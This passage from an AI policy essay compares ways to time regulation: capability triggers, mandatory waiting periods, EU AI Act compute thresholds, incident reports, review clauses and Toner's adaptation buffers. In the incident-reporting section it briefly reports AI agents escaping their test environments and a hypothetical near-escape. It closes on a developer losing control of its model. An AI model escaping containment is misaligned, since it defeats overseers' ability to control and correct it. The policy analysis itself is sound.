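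A better reply is to set the trigger below the dangerous level. How far below depends on how long the safeguards take to build and how fast the ability is growing. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build, and the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as it did between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In that year, that length would double about 2.6 times, growing about sixfold. If models become dangerous when they can complete tasks of a certain length, the trigger should fire when they can complete tasks a sixth as long.

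If progress then becomes twice as fast, the same trigger gives only six months' warning. To get a full year's warning, legislators would have had to set the trigger at about one thirty-fifth of the dangerous length. That would cover many harmless models, and a legislator who expected slower progress would find it absurdly strict.

Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin of this kind, a "6x scaling buffer", measured by the scale of training instead of task length. The company admitted in 2024 that its methods couldn't predict the buffer with confidence and that it had relied partly on rough predictions. Capability triggers therefore still need a forecast, but it is more manageable because a regulator has to estimate only how fast one ability will grow over the next year or so, and can correct the estimate within months.

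Another solution is a trigger that needs no test. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for AI research, and Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait would start when training finishes, and everyone inside the company knows when that is, so there is much less to argue about. However, the effect may be small. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results depend on a forecasting model that its makers know has gone wrong, but the explanation for them is convincing.

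### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold applies to any model whose training used more than a stated amount of computation. Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties, such as testing the model and protecting it against theft. Developers can estimate how much computation they will use before training begins, so this rule gives earlier warning than any test of the finished model.

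The threshold gets less useful over time because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation. Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that an ability that at first requires one of the world's best computing clusters can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Suppose that a dangerous ability first takes 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold, and that the requirement halves every year. Developers could then build models with that ability below the threshold after 3.3 years, less time than the EU took to apply its rules for general-purpose models.

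Changing the threshold doesn't fully solve this. The Commission can amend it without a new Act, but a lower threshold would cover many ordinary products, and a higher one would exempt more of the dangerous models. Toner distinguishes between two kinds of target. Computation is a good way to identify whichever models are currently the most advanced, but a poor way to control a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner to attack a power grid, because the computation required for that ability keeps falling.

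### Incident reports and review clauses

Incident reporting relies on things that have already gone wrong, so nobody has to predict anything. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 generally gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report. A real accident can also persuade people who ignore forecasts. Amodei and von der Leyen both cited AI agents' escapes from their test environments when they called for a slower pace in September 2026.

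These incident reports are less useful for a danger that isn't preceded by smaller incidents. The Act defines serious incidents mainly by actual harm, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a developer might not have to report an agent that almost escaped. Aviation regulators learn a lot from reports of near misses, and AI regulators could ask for such reports too. But they would still depend on the developer to notice what its agents had done and to admit it.

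A review clause makes officials reconsider a law on a fixed schedule. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission must evaluate by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, whether the list of high-risk areas needs to grow. This suits legislators who don't trust any forecast, because they only have to agree to review the law later.

If the length of task AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, however, it would double about ten times in the four years between reviews. A review also ends in a report, and changing the law afterwards takes more time, perhaps about a year for a simple change, judging by the 2026 amendment. Legislators who reopen a law can also weaken it, as they did in that amendment when they postponed the high-risk duties as well as adding bans. A shorter interval, or a review that starts when a model passes a capability threshold, would reduce the delay but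 give companies more opportunities to lobby.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposes that governments use a period she calls the adaptation buffer to prepare society for a dangerous AI ability, instead of trying to keep the ability secret forever. The buffer begins when developers can clearly see that the most advanced models have the ability or soon will, and ends when bad actors can get a model that has it.

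For hacking, this could mean helping power and water companies improve their security and building the newest AI into defensive software. For biology, Toner's examples include checking who orders synthetic DNA, working on broad vaccines, monitoring for new diseases and storing protective equipment. She stresses that she isn't an expert in either field and that these are only a sketch. She thought one buffer had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving beginners meaningful help in making known biological threats.

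Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make the general case for such measures in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that controlling which AI systems people develop and how those systems spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds the example of nuclear weapons. Limiting their spread has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and it was feasible partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to produce. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

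Most adaptation measures are useful even if the forecast is wrong. A hospital with better computer security is safer from human hackers, and a stock of masks helps in a natural epidemic. In the earlier calculation, this reduces the loss from acting too soon, so someone who sees only a small chance of AGI in the next decade can still support these measures.

But the buffer may be too short. In two years, a government can buy masks and order DNA suppliers to check their customers, but it can't pass and apply a law at the EU's pace. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep the most advanced models private for a year or two before anyone releases an open equivalent, and researchers can get better at predicting which dangerous ability will come next. Trials of how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks already serve this purpose, although Anthropic's experience suggests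 that the results may come late.

Toner accepts that the strategy may fail. She is pessimistic about our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats appear within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also limits her argument to people who misuse AI. Societies have often adapted to the misuse of dangerous tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than humans. If the danger is that a developer loses control of its newest model, there may be no buffer, because the harm could begin before anyone outside the company has a copy.
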